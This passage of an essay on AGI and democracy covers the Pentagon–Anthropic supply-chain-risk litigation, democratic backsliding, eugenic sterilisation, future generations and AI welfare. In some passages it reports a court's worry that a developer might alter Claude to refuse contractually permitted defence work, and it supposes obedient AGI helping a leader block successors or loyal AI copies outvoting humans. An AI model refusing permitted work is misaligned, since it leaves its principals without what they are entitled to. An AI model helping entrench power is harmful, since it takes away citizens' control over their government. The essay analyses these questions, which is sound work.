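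In February Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. Within hours OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in March and had to do so in two courts because the government had relied on two separate legal powers.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco in August, finding that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. She saw no clear basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. The ruling barred the government from enforcing its measures against the company, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

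A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation of Anthropic by two votes to one (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract. The Pentagon could therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

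The Pentagon and Anthropic each had part of a democratic case. The Pentagon answers to elected officials, but if the law is its only limit, its own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and a judge may never review a secret programme. Anthropic's limits would have protected citizens, but a company that can veto surveillance can also veto something most voters want. Congress has the best claim to settle the question, and it could do so by passing a law on both uses.

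The case shows that courts can still rule against a president over AI within months. It also shows that one supplier's refusal achieves little when a competitor is willing to take its place. Buying from several developers, which Davidson and colleagues recommend as a protection against coups, also helps a government bypass a developer that refuses.

Katsas's reasoning could make it risky for developers to build law-following AI. Suppose a developer trains a military model to refuse unlawful orders, and it refuses an order that the Pentagon considers lawful. Under the ruling's logic, officials might reasonably treat the developer as a security risk for building a model that could refuse. A statute requiring models to refuse unlawful orders would protect the developer better than a contract or the company's own policy.

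### Governments that become less democratic

AGI could far outlast any particular government. V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg institute that uses thousands of experts to score countries, estimates in its *Democracy Report 2026* that 74% of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2025. It counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, and found that 44 countries were becoming more autocratic. For the first time in more than 50 years, it no longer classes the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, as a liberal democracy, though it still counts the country as an electoral democracy.

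Researchers disagree about whether democracy is declining worldwide. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) looked at facts that need little judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline. Expert ratings may have fallen because the experts became more pessimistic. V-Dem's defenders answer that modern leaders often weaken courts and newspapers while still holding elections, and that counting election results can miss this.

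Democracies can also recover. Marina Nord and colleagues (2025) found that 52% of shifts towards autocracy since 1900 ended in a turn back towards democracy. Over the last 30 years the share was 73%. In Brazil and Zambia, for example, voters removed presidents who had weakened their countries' institutions.

A country with AGI might find it harder to recover from a leader who undermines its institutions. When a president spends eight years weakening the courts, a successor can usually repair the damage. With obedient AGI, that president might be able to prevent any successor from taking office. If, for illustration, each four-year term carried a 10% chance of electing such a leader, the chance of electing at least one over 12 terms would be 72%. The safeguards have to hold against that leader, so how well they work under an ordinary president is a poor guide to how safe the country is.

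Some checks on American presidents have weakened. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court has let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. If the president can dismiss the director of an AI regulator, the agency could still protect people from companies, but it would do less to protect them from the president.

Voters may not restrain those in power either. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between imaginary candidates, some of whom supported undemocratic measures such as ignoring unfavourable court rulings. Most people stayed with the candidate whose party and policies they preferred. Similarly, governments in Australia and the Netherlands still won elections after causing scandals such as Robodebt.

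### Harms that a majority approves

A democracy can respond quickly to its voters, obey its courts and still do terrible things. In 1907 Indiana passed the world's first compulsory eugenic sterilisation law, to stop people the state considered unfit from having children. Around 30 other states followed. Over the next seven decades, these states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them poor or disabled.

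In a 1937 survey by Fortune magazine, about two thirds of Americans supported compulsory sterilisation of people then called "mental defectives". Many scientists and reformers agreed, so a politician who consulted the best-known experts would have heard much the same view.

The courts failed as well. Virginia chose Carrie Buck, a young woman who had become pregnant after a rape, to test its sterilisation law. Her lawyer had sat on the board of the institution that wanted to sterilise her, and he was a friend of the man who had drafted the law. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one, and doctors sterilised Buck that October. Her daughter, whom a social worker had judged abnormal as a baby, later made her school's honour roll.

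Dividing power among many states and officials saved some people from sterilisation, but it did not stop the practice. Pennsylvania's governor vetoed a sterilisation bill in 1905. Indiana's highest court struck down that state's first sterilisation law in 1921, but legislators passed a new one six years later.

An AGI that obeyed the law would have helped carry out eugenic sterilisation laws. Harry Laughlin, a leading eugenicist, wanted the United States to sterilise about 15 million people over two generations. The states never came close, partly because each operation needed an institution, a hearing and a willing surgeon. A state with AGI could use it to search everyone's school and medical records in an afternoon and schedule the hearings. The public took decades to turn against eugenics, and officials with AGI could have done far more harm before dissenters changed people's minds.

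A constitutional right to refuse medical treatment would have protected Buck only if judges had enforced it, and the judges of 1927 shared many of the legislators' prejudices. People today may approve of something that later generations will find just as shocking, and an AGI trained on present laws and values could make the mistake harder to notice. This is one reason to let every important rule that an AGI enforces expire unless legislators renew it.

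### Those who have no vote

Elected leaders have the least incentive to protect people who cannot vote. These include foreigners and children, though many parents will vote with their children in mind. Future generations cannot vote either, and no leader has to answer to them, yet a permanent mistake with AGI would harm them most.

Some countries have appointed commissioners to represent future generations. Israel's parliament created such a post in 2001. The commissioner could comment on bills and demand time to examine them, but parliament did not appoint a successor when his term ended in 2006. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016, who can advise and criticise public bodies but cannot veto their decisions. A representative with enough power to stop a popular policy antagonises the people who can abolish the post.

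Animals cannot vote, and people kill more than 80 billion land animals for food every year, usually with majority approval. If AGI made factory farming cheaper, a perfectly functioning democracy might do more of it. Whether this would count as a catastrophe depends on how much animals matter morally, and it would not count under a definition that considers only people.

AI systems might one day be able to suffer, though nobody knows how to tell. If they could, a democracy might mistreat enormous numbers of them without breaking any law or upsetting many voters. Giving them the vote would create a different danger, because software is easy to copy. In a country with 50 million human voters, a company running 51 million copies of a loyal system would win every election. A constitution could instead protect them from cruelty without letting them vote, as animal welfare laws do for animals. But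 a human majority would still decide how strong that protection was and whether to keep it.
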